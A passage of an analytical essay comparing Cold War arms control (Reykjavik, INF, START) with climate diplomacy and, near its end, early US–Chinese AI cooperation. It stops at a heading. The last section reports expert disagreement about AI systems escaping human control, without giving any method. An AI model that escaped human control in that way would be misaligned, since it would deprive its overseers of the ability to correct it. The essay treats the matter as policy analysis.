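The difference over years 6 to 10 mattered because the United States was ahead in bombers and cruise missiles. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Reagan said during this discussion that it would be fine with him to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it." Reagan suggested that their negotiators in Geneva draft the agreement for Gorbachev to sign in the United States.

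It is hard to say how close the two men were to agreement. Hunt and Reynolds find it unclear from the minutes which weapons they thought they were abolishing by this point. Shultz told Reagan afterwards that they had been nowhere near agreeing on whether to abolish strategic arms or ballistic missiles.

The talks broke down over the word "laboratories". Gorbachev said people in Moscow would call him a fool if he let the Americans test a space defence while he was destroying his missiles. Reagan said he had promised the American people not to give up SDI, and asked Gorbachev to accept his wording as a favour. Gorbachev answered that he would have understood a request to buy American grain, but that this was a matter of principle. Reagan passed Shultz a note that read "Am I wrong?", and Shultz whispered that he was right.

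The dispute became more serious as the proposed cuts grew deeper, because a weak defence becomes useful once the other side has few warheads left. Gorbachev's briefing papers warned that without limits on SDI, Soviet cuts would help the United States gain a decisive advantage. Reagan replied that there would be no missiles left by the time anyone deployed a defence. But Gorbachev would have had to rely on that promise for ten years while he disarmed, and the American text left bombers and cruise missiles in place. During the night a Soviet adviser, Georgy Arbatov, had told Nitze that the American offer required "an exceptional level of trust".

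Blanton and Savranskaya write in *Reykjavik* that both leaders dreamed of abolishing nuclear weapons but had different fears. Reagan feared that a madman would one day build a missile, and he compared SDI to the gas masks people kept after banning chemical weapons. Gorbachev feared a surprise attack like Hitler's 1941 invasion, but launched from space.

If the scientists were right, either Reagan or Gorbachev could have conceded on SDI without giving up much. Soviet experts had told Gorbachev that SDI probably would not work and would be cheap to counter. Shultz later said that agreeing to confine SDI research to the laboratory would have been like giving Gorbachev "the sleeves from our vest", because the research would have stayed there for two decades anyway. He did not tell Reagan this during the negotiations.

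### From abolition to a smaller treaty

Many Western leaders and officials were appalled by how far Reagan had gone. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, flew to see him and got a joint statement reaffirming nuclear deterrence. Reagan ordered his military chiefs to study how to do without ballistic missiles within ten years, and the head of the army told him that modernising the army by then would cost $180 billion. According to Wilson, the chiefs' final conclusion, in April 1987, was that the United States could give up the missiles with no extra risk or at no extra cost, but not both. Reagan's national security adviser recommended not pursuing the idea further for the time being.

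Gorbachev also backed away from his earlier position, in a more helpful way. On 30 October 1986 the Politburo decided to accept tests of missile defences on the ground and in the air, but not in space. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) calls this a significant step towards the American position. But when the foreign ministers met in Vienna a few days later, Shultz refused to negotiate over what the ABM Treaty allowed, so the concession led to no agreement.

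The main change came on 28 February 1987, when Gorbachev "untied the package" by offering to settle intermediate-range missiles separately from SDI. The two governments no longer had to agree about missile defence. In April he told Shultz that he would also give up missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres. The Soviet Union had about 160 of these in service and the United States had none, but Shultz had instructions to insist on the right to build some. In July the Politburo extended the ban to Asia, and in August West Germany agreed to give up its own Pershing missiles.

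Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline of 1 June 1991, according to the historian Stephan Kieninger, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American.

The 1987 treaty allowed the kind of inspections Moscow had resisted in the test ban talks. Each side declared how many missiles it had and where they were. Inspectors checked the declarations, watched the other side destroy the missiles, and could visit declared sites at short notice for 13 years. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. A complete ban made the inspectors' work easier, because finding a single banned missile would prove a violation.

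The INF Treaty was deep by the standard of Downs and colleagues. The United States gave up missiles it had begun deploying despite fierce protests only four years earlier, and the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many. But the missiles carried a small share of the superpowers' roughly 60,000 warheads, and each side could keep the nuclear explosives it removed from them.

In July 1991, Gorbachev and Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which applied to long-range weapons the limits of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers that Nitze and Akhromeyev had worked out in Reykjavik. Von Hippel (2026), in *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*, estimates that in 1985 the United States had about 12,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 10,000. The real cuts were smaller than these figures suggest,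 because a bomber full of bombs counted as one warhead.

START took four years longer than the INF Treaty, partly because the American military objected to inspections that the Soviets had already accepted. Until 1989, the Soviet government also made START conditional on limits to SDI. START's effect is harder to judge, because the Soviet Union collapsed five months after the signing and Russia could not have afforded such a large arsenal for long.

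Neither treaty lasted as long as its negotiators hoped. INF inspections ended in 2001. By 2017 Russia had begun deploying a cruise missile that violated the INF treaty, and the United States withdrew on 2 August 2019. According to von Hippel, the United States was also eager to match China's land-based missiles, which the treaty had never covered. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

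### Scientists and protesters

The simplest explanation for these treaties is that two unusual leaders wanted them, but several other groups also have a claim to credit. One was a network of scientists that came close to being an epistemic community in Haas's sense. Two of Gorbachev's advisers, the physicists Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, had reviewed missile defence for the Soviet government. Sagdeev writes in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* that they had learned from discussions with American physicists who had advised Washington on nuclear weapons. Velikhov also led a committee of Soviet scientists that corresponded with the Federation of American Scientists. Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* that networks like these influenced Soviet policy.

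Contacts between Soviet and American scientists made inspection look less threatening. In July 1986 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov arranged for an American environmental group to set up seismic stations around the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan, which would have greatly surprised the negotiators of 1958.

Their influence over SDI is harder to establish. In March 1986 Gorbachev told colleagues that perhaps they should not be so afraid of SDI, so he had heard the argument well before Reykjavik, but he still let the summit fail over SDI. In February 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, told a Moscow conference that SDI was "a Maginot Line in space", after the French fortifications that Germany went round in 1940. That same month Gorbachev stopped making a treaty on intermediate-range missiles conditional on limits to SDI.

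The timing suggests that Sakharov helped, but Gorbachev had other reasons. Three days before the announcement, his adviser Alexander Yakovlev had sent him a long memorandum arguing that the package limited Soviet options and let Reagan blame Moscow for the deadlock. Gorbachev probably wanted to make the concession for political reasons, and the scientists probably helped convince him that it was safe.

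Some of the best evidence for the scientists' influence also comes from people who took part. The physicist Frank von Hippel led the Federation of American Scientists in its talks with Velikhov's group. In *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3* (Kurokawa and von Hippel, 2021), he recalls that the Americans hoped the Soviet scientists had influence but did not know whether they did until Gorbachev took over.

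Whatever their influence, these scientists did not create a consensus between the two governments. The United States kept funding SDI, and the Soviet Union kept objecting to it. Soviet scientists helped mainly by persuading Gorbachev that he could accept the disagreement.

Wittner gives most of the credit to protesters. In the early 1980s huge crowds marched against the new missiles in Western Europe, and in the United States a campaign to freeze both sides' nuclear arsenals won the support of the Democratic Party. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, recalled a "huge effort" to counter the freeze campaign. Congress refused to pay for most of the MX missiles that Reagan wanted and tied its support for the rest to serious arms talks. A State Department official joked to one campaigner that "we got the idea" for the zero option "from your banners", and Reagan said that it came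 out of the politics of the protests.

Protest also had some influence in Moscow. Gorbachev told the Politburo in February 1987 that untying the package would be a response to world opinion.

The weakness in this account is that the protesters failed in their main aim of stopping the American missiles, which began arriving in Western Europe in late 1983. Kieninger, following Shultz, argues that the deployment persuaded Moscow to negotiate seriously. Wittner answers that Gorbachev and his aides denied that American strength had intimidated them. But Gorbachev also called the Pershing II "a gun pressed to our temple" when he told his staff to get it out of Europe, so the missiles clearly worried him. Protest probably explains why Washington had proposed a zero option, and the deployment helps to explain why Moscow accepted it.

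### Money and negotiators

Gorbachev had strong economic reasons to end the arms race. Hunt and Reynolds put Soviet military spending at 20 to 30 percent of national output. Before Reykjavik, he warned his aides that without compromise they would be drawn into a race "beyond our power". Even a limited response to SDI would have cost an estimated $30–40 billion. Yegor Ligachev, who later became one of his conservative critics, agreed that neither superpower could carry the burden any longer.

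But the economy was not much healthier under Gorbachev's predecessors, who walked out of the arms talks in 1983. Brezhnev had wanted Western credits and technology in the early 1970s and kept arming anyway. Economic strain explains why a Soviet leader might want to spend less, but not why Gorbachev gave up more missiles than the United States, let in inspectors or proposed abolishing nuclear weapons. Scrapping intermediate-range missiles that the Soviet Union had already built was also unlikely to save much money.

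Officials had to turn the leaders' wishes into treaty terms, and the most useful officials did not share those wishes. Nitze doubted both the abolition of nuclear weapons and SDI, but he worked out the START limits with Akhromeyev. Shultz kept the INF talks going while Weinberger tried to obstruct them.

Skilled negotiators could not make a treaty by themselves, though. In July 1982, on a walk in the woods, Nitze and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, sketched a deal on intermediate-range missiles. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe, and the United States would not deploy the Pershing II. Moscow rejected it that September. Four years later Nitze was negotiating for the same president over many of the same missiles. The biggest difference was that Gorbachev now led the Soviet Union.

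### Under other leaders

Reagan dealt with three Soviet leaders before Gorbachev and reached no arms treaty with any of them. Konstantin Chernenko's government agreed in January 1985 to resume talks, so some limit on intermediate-range missiles might have followed if he or someone like him had stayed in power. An agreement under such a leader to abolish the missiles, with foreign inspectors living beside a Soviet missile factory, seems very unlikely. A more cautious reformer than Gorbachev would have faced the same budget pressures and might have settled for a ceiling on both sides' missiles, as the superpowers had in the 1970s.

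Gorbachev was probably close to indispensable for the INF Treaty, but several other American presidents could have signed one like it. Bush did not share Reagan's hope of abolishing nuclear weapons but still signed START with Gorbachev. Walter Mondale, who ran against Reagan in 1984, supported the nuclear freeze and would hardly have insisted on SDI, so he might have reached a deal on strategic weapons sooner. But he would have found it harder than Reagan to get a treaty past the Senate's conservatives. A president who took the advice of Perle and Weinberger might have refused what Gorbachev offered.

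These are guesses, and a single case can do little to confirm them. Gorbachev came to power when the Soviet budget was tightening, the new American missiles were in place and Western publics were demanding arms control. No other case combines the same pressures with a different leader, so nobody can confidently separate the effects of his convictions from those of his circumstances.

A single sound counterexample would refute the claim that rivals need scientific consensus before they can cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, and the INF Treaty changed what they did. Nearly all experts had agreed since the 1950s that a nuclear war would kill an enormous number of people. Defenders of the claim could say that this was the consensus that mattered, but the arsenals mostly grew over the three decades after it formed. Experts still disagreed about whether nuclear weapons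 prevented war and whether a missile shield would make it more likely. Reagan and Gorbachev also disagreed about the shield, and there would probably have been no treaty if one had first had to convince the other.

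## Strong scientific agreement and weak cooperation on climate change

The INF Treaty came about while experts still disagreed about nuclear weapons. Climate change is nearly the opposite case. Experts agree that people are warming the planet, but after more than thirty years of negotiations between governments, global greenhouse gas emissions are far higher than when the talks began.

### How strong the agreement is

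Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to review published research. *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* (Hai, 2025) traces how the IPCC's reports have assessed whether human activity is warming the atmosphere. The first report, in 1990, treated this as uncertain. Scientists already knew that greenhouse gases trap heat, but they could not yet separate human-caused warming from natural swings in the temperature record. The wording had strengthened to "very likely" by 2007 and "extremely likely" by 2013, according to Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger*. In 2021 the IPCC called human influence "unequivocal".

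Governments have a say in that wording, so separate measurements of scientists' views are useful. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues published a review of the abstracts of 11,944 papers from 1991 to 2011. About two-thirds of the abstracts took no position on the cause of warming, and 97 percent of the rest attributed it to humans.

Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, repeated the exercise for later research. They rated 3,000 abstracts drawn at random from 88,125 papers, without seeing the authors' or journals' names. They excluded 282 that were not about the climate itself. Four of the remaining 2,718 denied or played down the human cause of climate change, and the other 99.85 percent did not dispute it.

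That figure counts abstracts that took no position as agreeing, and most of them took none. Only 19 explicitly named humans as the main cause. Without the abstracts that took no position, the figure is 99.53 percent. Lynas and his co-authors defend the broader count by arguing that few scientists restate what their field takes for granted, just as geologists don't keep endorsing plate tectonics. They also searched for sceptical papers, using a program to pick out the 1,000 whose vocabulary most resembled that of earlier sceptical work, with words such as "cosmic" and "rays". Of those, 28 were sceptical.

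The other way to measure agreement is to survey scientists. A 2009 survey by Peter Doran and Maggie Zimmerman found that 80 percent of Earth scientists, and 97.4 percent of those who actively published on climate, thought humans were causing global warming. Ten years later, Myers, Doran and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus revisited*, invited 10,929 geoscientists to answer similar questions and received 2,780 replies. Of the 153 people they could independently confirm as climate experts, 98.7 percent said warming was mostly due to human activity. Three-quarters of those invited did not reply, and those who did may have cared more about the subject. But this is unlikely to have hidden a large group of dissenting experts, since counts of papers show almost the same level of agreement.

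### What governments did meanwhile

| Years | IPCC on whether humans are warming the planet | Main decisions by governments |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1992 | Uncertain | Framework convention, with no binding cuts |
| 1995–1997 | The balance of evidence suggests a human influence | Kyoto Protocol, with binding cuts for industrial countries only |
| 2001 | Likely for most recent warming | The United States rejects Kyoto |
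| 2007–2009 | Very likely | The Copenhagen conference fails to agree on a binding treaty |
| 2013–2015 | Extremely likely | Paris Agreement, in which each country sets its own target |
| 2021–2026 | Unequivocal | Pledges fall short, and the United States leaves the Paris Agreement |

Governments adopted the first climate treaty before scientists had reached a consensus on human influence on the climate. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 committed its members to preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate, but did not specify how much interference was dangerous. Rich countries agreed only to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The United States was the first industrialised country to ratify it, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, and every country eventually joined.

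The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was more demanding. Industrial countries had to cut their emissions to an average of about 5 percent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012, while China, India and other developing countries had no limits. The US Senate had already voted 95–0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. President Bill Clinton never submitted Kyoto for ratification, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada later withdrew. The countries that stayed in met their targets as a group, partly because Soviet-era industry collapsed after 1990. Raustiala warned against counting this kind of compliance as success.

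At Copenhagen in 2009, governments failed to agree on a binding successor to the Kyoto Protocol that covered all countries. A few leaders, including those of the United States and China, instead drafted a short accord to which countries could attach voluntary pledges. The Paris Agreement of 2015 is based on such pledges. It aims to keep warming well below 2°C, and if possible to 1.5°C. Each country chooses its own target, renews it every five years, and faces no penalty for missing it.

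Emissions reached the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to UN Environment Programme (UNEP) figures in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). They grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015, and by 0.8 percent a year since 2016. These rates imply that annual emissions are roughly 65 percent higher than in 1990. Emissions barely changed between 2024 and 2025, but the uncertainty is too large to say that they have peaked.

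UNEP expects about 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, and 2.6°C if countries fulfill their latest pledges, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). Rogelj (2026), a scientist who worked on the assessment, puts warming at 2.1°C in the most optimistic case, in which countries also meet their long-term promises of net zero emissions. The pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035. A good chance of staying below 2°C would require a 24 percent cut, according to UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

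The latest annual conference, COP31, ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026, two days late and without its main agreement. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected a proposed "Antalya pact" because it had no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. A small group of countries had blocked such a reference, according to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026). The conference works by consensus, so each side could block what the other wanted.

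In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the advocacy group Third World Network, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the collapse on the EU's threat to walk out. They say many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weak terms on money for poorer countries. Whoever was at fault, the main disputes were over fossil fuels and finance, and agreement about the cause of warming did not resolve them.

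The United States is meanwhile leaving the whole system of climate cooperation. Its second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, according to an official notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). Earlier that month, President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the IPCC and the 1992 convention, according to WRI's *STATEMENT* (2026). The exit from the convention takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to a second notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). When Trump gave the order, no other country had announced plans to leave the convention. Eighteen members of the US House of Representatives went to Antalya to argue for renewed cooperation, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) notes that their visit did not change the country's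 status.

### Agreement about causes, not about what to do

The surveys and counts of papers measured agreement on one question, whether humans are the main cause of warming. Governments also need to know how much warming to expect, at what level of warming the worst dangers begin, which emissions cuts are worth their cost, and who should make them. Experts agree much less on these questions, some of which are not scientific.

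In 1990, the IPCC estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually cause between 1.5 and 4.5°C of warming. It gave the same range in 2013, when it was almost certain that humans were causing climate change, and narrowed it to between 2.5 and 4°C only in 2021. A government that fully accepted the 2013 report could still expect either a manageable problem or a very severe one.

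Scientists are even less certain where dangerous thresholds lie, such as the point at which an ice sheet begins to collapse irreversibly. This kind of uncertainty ruined cooperation in the laboratory experiments. The 1.5°C limit is a target that governments chose, not a threshold of this kind, and UNEP says that each extra fraction of a degree above it raises the risk of irreversible change.

Governments can therefore miss the 1.5°C limit without an immediate catastrophe, and the target can change. UNEP has now concluded that warming will pass 1.5°C, so its new benchmark allows a peak of 1.7 to 1.8°C followed by a return to 1.5°C by the end of the century. Countries' pledges are closer to this benchmark than to the old one, but Rogelj warns that the smaller gap is not a sign of progress, because it shrank only when the old benchmark became unattainable.

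Economists who accept the same climate science have disagreed about how much to spend. In a 2006 report to the British government, Nicholas Stern recommended deep and immediate cuts in emissions, while William Nordhaus favoured smaller cuts at first. Much of the difference came from how heavily they discounted the future. Stern used a rate of 1.4 percent a year, which justifies spending about $25 today to prevent $100 of damage a century from now. Nordhaus's rate averaged around 4 percent, which justifies spending only about $2. Climate scientists can't settle that dispute, since it is partly about how much people today owe to those not yet born.

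Established facts about emissions don't settle each country's fair share either. The United States has emitted more carbon dioxide than any other country since the industrial revolution, but China now emits more than twice as much each year as the United States does. Americans still emit more per person than people in China. Each of these facts suggests a different division of the burden. In the terms used earlier, there is strong consensus about the cause of climate change but weak consensus about almost everything a treaty has to specify.

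A defender of the precondition claim could say that the results have been poor because states have not yet had the consensus they need. That explanation has some merit for thresholds. But if the consensus must also cover costs and fair shares, the claim comes close to requiring that states agree on the terms of a treaty before they can agree on a treaty.

### Who writes the official consensus

The IPCC's scientists write long technical reports, each with a short Summary for Policymakers. Governments go through the summary line by line with the scientists, and nothing goes into it without consensus. During work on the Sixth Assessment Report, China asked to replace "the phase-out of fossil fuels" with weaker wording, and Saudi Arabia and India wanted it removed. The approved summary on cutting emissions used "phase-out" only once, about something else. In December 2023 the United Arab Emirates,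 which presided over that year's UN climate conference, claimed there was "no science" behind demands for a phase-out.

Hai studied such disputes using data on 574 statements from six summaries, which governments approved in 2013–14 and 2021–23. The *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, a non-governmental reporting service, had recorded which countries asked to change a draft statement and which opposed the change. Hai used these records to estimate each country's position on a single line, with countries close together if they tended to take the same side.

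Hai found that the main division ran mainly between large polluters, with older industrial countries such as the United States towards one end and newer ones such as India towards the other. One might instead expect it to run between large polluters, which want the danger to look smaller, and vulnerable countries such as Tuvalu, which want it to look larger. A country's voting record in the UN General Assembly, which shows how far it supports an American-led world order, explained 48 percent of the differences in position, while its total emissions explained 13 percent. Older industrial countries may prefer a summary that emphasizes fast-growing emissions in China and India, while China and India may prefer one that emphasizes who caused the problem.

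Hai then asked whether more certain science produced less conflict. The IPCC labels most of its statements with a level of confidence, so Hai could compare firm findings with tentative ones. Hai scored each pair of countries on each statement as 100 if they took the same side, −100 if they took opposite sides and 0 if they did not interact. Pairs far apart in UN politics clashed more often, but this tendency was roughly a third weaker on the least certain statements than on the most certain.

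Hai suggests that large polluters can unite to emphasise the doubt in a vague finding, since doing so serves them all, but that a firm finding leaves them arguing over who should take the blame. This argument resembles the veil of uncertainty.

The effect is small. The United States and Saudi Arabia took the same side on 14 of the 574 statements and opposite sides on 22. For a pair like this, moving from the firmest science to the most tentative would add about two agreements. Contrary to part of Hai's theory, differences in emissions did not predict disagreement at any level of certainty. The records also have gaps, since small delegations rarely speak and the *Bulletin* sometimes ends a list of countries with "and others". All six summaries were written after the basic science was firm, so they are weak evidence of how governments would behave if experts were really divided.

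The study still matters for the precondition claim because it suggests that negotiation can produce an official consensus. A researcher who uses an IPCC summary to show that experts agreed before governments did may be partly measuring agreement among governments. Dimitrov's comparison of ozone and forests may have a similar weakness because it used official assessments to judge what was known at the time.

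None of this casts much doubt on the human cause of warming. Lynas, Myers and their colleagues found that papers and scientists almost unanimously agree on it, and no government had to approve those results. Bargaining seems more likely to distort what a summary says about remedies and responsibility, the parts a treaty depends on most. Agreement on a diluted text may not help much either, because, as Hai points out, governments that agree on weak science may then make a weak treaty or none.

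### Free riders or losers at home

The usual explanation for weak cooperation is free riding, which can lead a country to do too little even when it fully accepts the science.

Aklin and Mildenberger argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2018; published in *Global Environmental Politics* in 2020) that the free-riding explanation has far more influence than its evidence justifies. They see climate policy as mainly a fight within each country between those who would gain from it and those who would lose, such as coal and oil producers. They reviewed statistics, archives and interviews with officials, and found that governments adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did and of whether a treaty was in place to limit free riding. They also found that the evidence consistent with free riding was equally consistent with domestic conflict.

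It is hard to tell from the Senate's 95–0 vote whether senators were worried about free riding or wanted to protect domestic companies. They said they did not want America to pay while China did not, but a senator who only wanted to protect a coal company would have given the same reason.

Later American policy is easier to interpret. The United States joined the Paris Agreement under Barack Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and left again under Trump. Neither the science nor other countries' emissions followed this pattern, so changes in which domestic coalition held power explain the reversals much better. Other countries' behaviour casts doubt on the idea that countries act only if their rivals do. No other country followed when the United States first left, in 2020. In 2025 American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes, by far the largest increase of any country, but UNEP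 found that every other large economy either cut its carbon dioxide emissions or slowed their growth.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, took up the two predictions that Aklin and Mildenberger attribute to free-riding models: that countries will match each other's policies, and that they will do nothing without an agreement that limits free riding. Some standard models don't lead to either prediction. In the three-country pollution game described earlier, each country acting alone still cuts some pollution, and it cuts the same amount whatever the others do. Their total cuts are a third of what would be best for all three. So a government that passes climate laws without waiting for others may still be free riding, if it would have passed stricter ones under an enforceable deal.

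In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran public opinion experiments in ten large emitters to test whether one country's pledge makes people elsewhere want their own government to do more. Unconditional pledges did, so other countries' behaviour has some influence on voters. Conditional pledges ("we will if you will"), which a free-riding model would recommend, had no such effect.

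The two explanations can also operate together. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation* argues that the costs of climate action fall heavily on fossil fuel producers, who lobby against it at home, and that this lobbying contributes to the collective international failure. Domestic conflict is probably the better explanation of why some countries do much more than others and why American policy keeps reversing. Free riding is still a good explanation of why even willing countries do less than would be best for the world.

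Some of the domestic opponents did dispute the science. Lynas and colleagues cite a count of 139 members of the US Congress in 2021 who refused to accept the evidence that humans cause climate change, and a 2016 survey in which only 27 percent of American adults knew that almost all scientists agreed. Expert consensus had not become a shared belief even within one country. That may have greatly reduced American cooperation, but it can't fully explain why cooperation is weak, because the pledges of governments that accept the science also add up to far too little.

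### Treaties or cheap solar panels?

Cooperation on climate change has been slow but has produced some results. Emissions have grown about half as fast since the Paris Agreement as they did before. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes a year, while another 124 added 7.2 billion. Even at the failed conference in Antalya, countries agreed on 36 items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, although many were procedural.

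Projected warming has fallen too. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, UNEP projected around 3 to 3.5°C of warming by the end of the century. It now projects 2.8°C under current policies. UNEP says the agreement played a key role in this drop, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025).

Technology probably deserves more of the credit. Electricity from new solar plants became about 90 percent cheaper between 2010 and 2023, and countries have installed solar and wind power faster than even the most optimistic forecasts made at the time of the Paris Agreement. If the treaty were the main cause, we would expect progress across the whole economy, since its temperature goal applies to all of it. But Rogelj reports that almost none of the economic changes UNEP tracks are on course, and that the few exceptions involve renewables.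 Emissions policy has worked best where the alternative became cheap, much as it did with CFCs.

The pledges seem to have had a modest direct effect. *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) put expected warming at 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries met their pledges, about 0.3°C lower than the previous year's estimate. But a change in method accounted for 0.1°C of that, and the American exit from the Paris Agreement would cancel another 0.1°C, so the new pledges lowered expected warming by roughly 0.1°C. Many countries also need stronger policies to meet their pledges, and Rogelj notes that those on track have typically set targets weaker than what they were already on course to achieve.

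Technology and policy are hard to separate, however, because policy helped make solar panels cheap. From 2000 Germany paid generous prices for solar electricity, which created much of the early demand for panels, and Chinese factories then drove down the cost of making them. Germany had a Kyoto target to meet, so the treaties may deserve some indirect credit. But it also had a strong Green party and a movement against nuclear power, and might have paid the subsidies without Kyoto, while China had industrial reasons to build the factories.

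My best reading of this evidence would be too precise if it came with percentages.

Cheaper technology probably accounts for most of the fall in projected warming. Treaties probably account for a smaller part, and much of their effect may have come from encouraging governments to subsidise the technology while it was still expensive.

### Deals between Washington and Beijing

Most climate diplomacy takes place among nearly 200 countries, few of which are rivals. The agreements between the United States and China are a closer test of cooperation between rivals, because the two countries compete for military and economic power and are the two largest emitters.

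At Copenhagen in 2009, the United States wanted outside checks on China's emissions, and China resisted them as an intrusion on its sovereignty. Test ban negotiators had faced a similar argument in 1959. In November 2014, Obama and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, announced targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions 26 to 28 percent below 2005 levels by 2025. China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak by around 2030, and by then it would get about 20 percent of its energy from sources other than fossil fuels. The announcement made the Paris Agreement much easier to negotiate, and the two countries formally joined it together in September 2016.

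Scientific consensus may have helped, since neither leader had to persuade the other that the problem was real. But the IPCC had been nearly as sure in 2009, when the talks failed. Other things had changed more since then. Smog had become a political problem for the Chinese government, which gave it its own reason to burn less coal, and both countries had come to expect cleaner energy to get cheaper.

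The deal may have done little to change either country's behavior. Each announced its own domestic plans, and neither made its promise depend on the other's. The United States missed its target, with emissions in 2025 only about a fifth below those of 2005. China's emissions may have stopped rising several years early. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* reports that UNEP thought they could peak in 2025. If China had been holding back only in return for American restraint, the American reversals should have changed its course, but so far they don't seem to have. Sadasivam (2025) describes China leading a race to build renewables while the United States isolated itself.

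Rivalry interrupted the talks in August 2022, although the science had not changed. China suspended them because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The two governments resumed contact later that year, and in November 2023 they agreed that their next targets would cover all greenhouse gases, not just carbon dioxide. China's 2035 target, which Xi announced in September 2025, covered them all, even though the United States was already withdrawing from the Paris Agreement.

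Competition now also affects the cost of cutting emissions. China makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries, so the cheapest way for the United States to use less fossil fuel is often to buy from its main rival. But American administrations of both parties have put tariffs on these goods.

The two countries cooperated most on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs spare the ozone layer but trap a lot of heat. Obama and Xi agreed in 2013 to work together on reducing them, and in 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to cover them. The amendment requires countries to cut their use of HFCs by more than 80 percent over about three decades. The two rivals accepted only voluntary targets for carbon dioxide. The scientific case for cutting both was strong, but substitutes for HFCs were available, relatively few companies made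 the chemicals, and the Montreal Protocol already had rules and trade restrictions that members accepted. Even so, China does not have to make its first cut until 2029, and global emissions of fluorinated gases, the group that includes HFCs, were still rising in 2025.

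## US–Chinese agreements on AI since 2024

The United States and China have started making promises about artificial intelligence while experts still disagree about how dangerous the technology is. If those promises lead to real restraint, they will be another counterexample to the claim that rivals need scientific consensus to cooperate, but so far they have required very little. The two countries' promises on climate change were also weak, although the science was strong.

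### What the experts agreed on

The most relevant danger here is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The International AI Safety Report, a review by about 100 experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, first covered this danger in January 2025. The experts broadly agreed that AI systems at the time were not capable enough to cause it, but they disagreed about the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but so serious that governments should prepare for it. The second edition, published in February 2026, found that experts were still divided.

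The experts could describe the danger in similar terms but could not agree on its size. Climate scientists agree far more about what causes global warming. According to Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance*, a summary of a discussion about a new UN scientific panel on AI, Bengio compared AI with climate science and talked about how hard it is to reach consensus on AI's risks and benefits. At the same event, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that governing AI well requires facts rather than hype.

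The American government supported neither effort to supply those facts. Time magazine reported that it declined to back the second edition of the safety report, and in February 2026 it voted against appointing the UN panel's 40 members, whom the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. The panel has since published a preliminary report on the risks and opportunities of AI. In ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, complains that commercial and geopolitical interests largely determine how fast AI develops and in what direction.

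A smaller group of scientists agrees on much more. In October 2023, Chinese and Western researchers met in England and signed a statement in which they warned of "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether". They wanted governments to require registration of every model above a certain capability level. The Center for Human-Compatible AI published the statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. At a later meeting in Venice, described in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others discussed how to enforce limits on AI development.

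These scientists come close to being an epistemic community in Haas's sense. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares their meetings to the Pugwash conferences, which it credits with helping to bring about agreements including the ABM Treaty and the ban on biological weapons. That is generous to Pugwash, since there is little evidence that it influenced policy on missile defence, and the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme despite the ban.

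### Geneva and Lima, 2024

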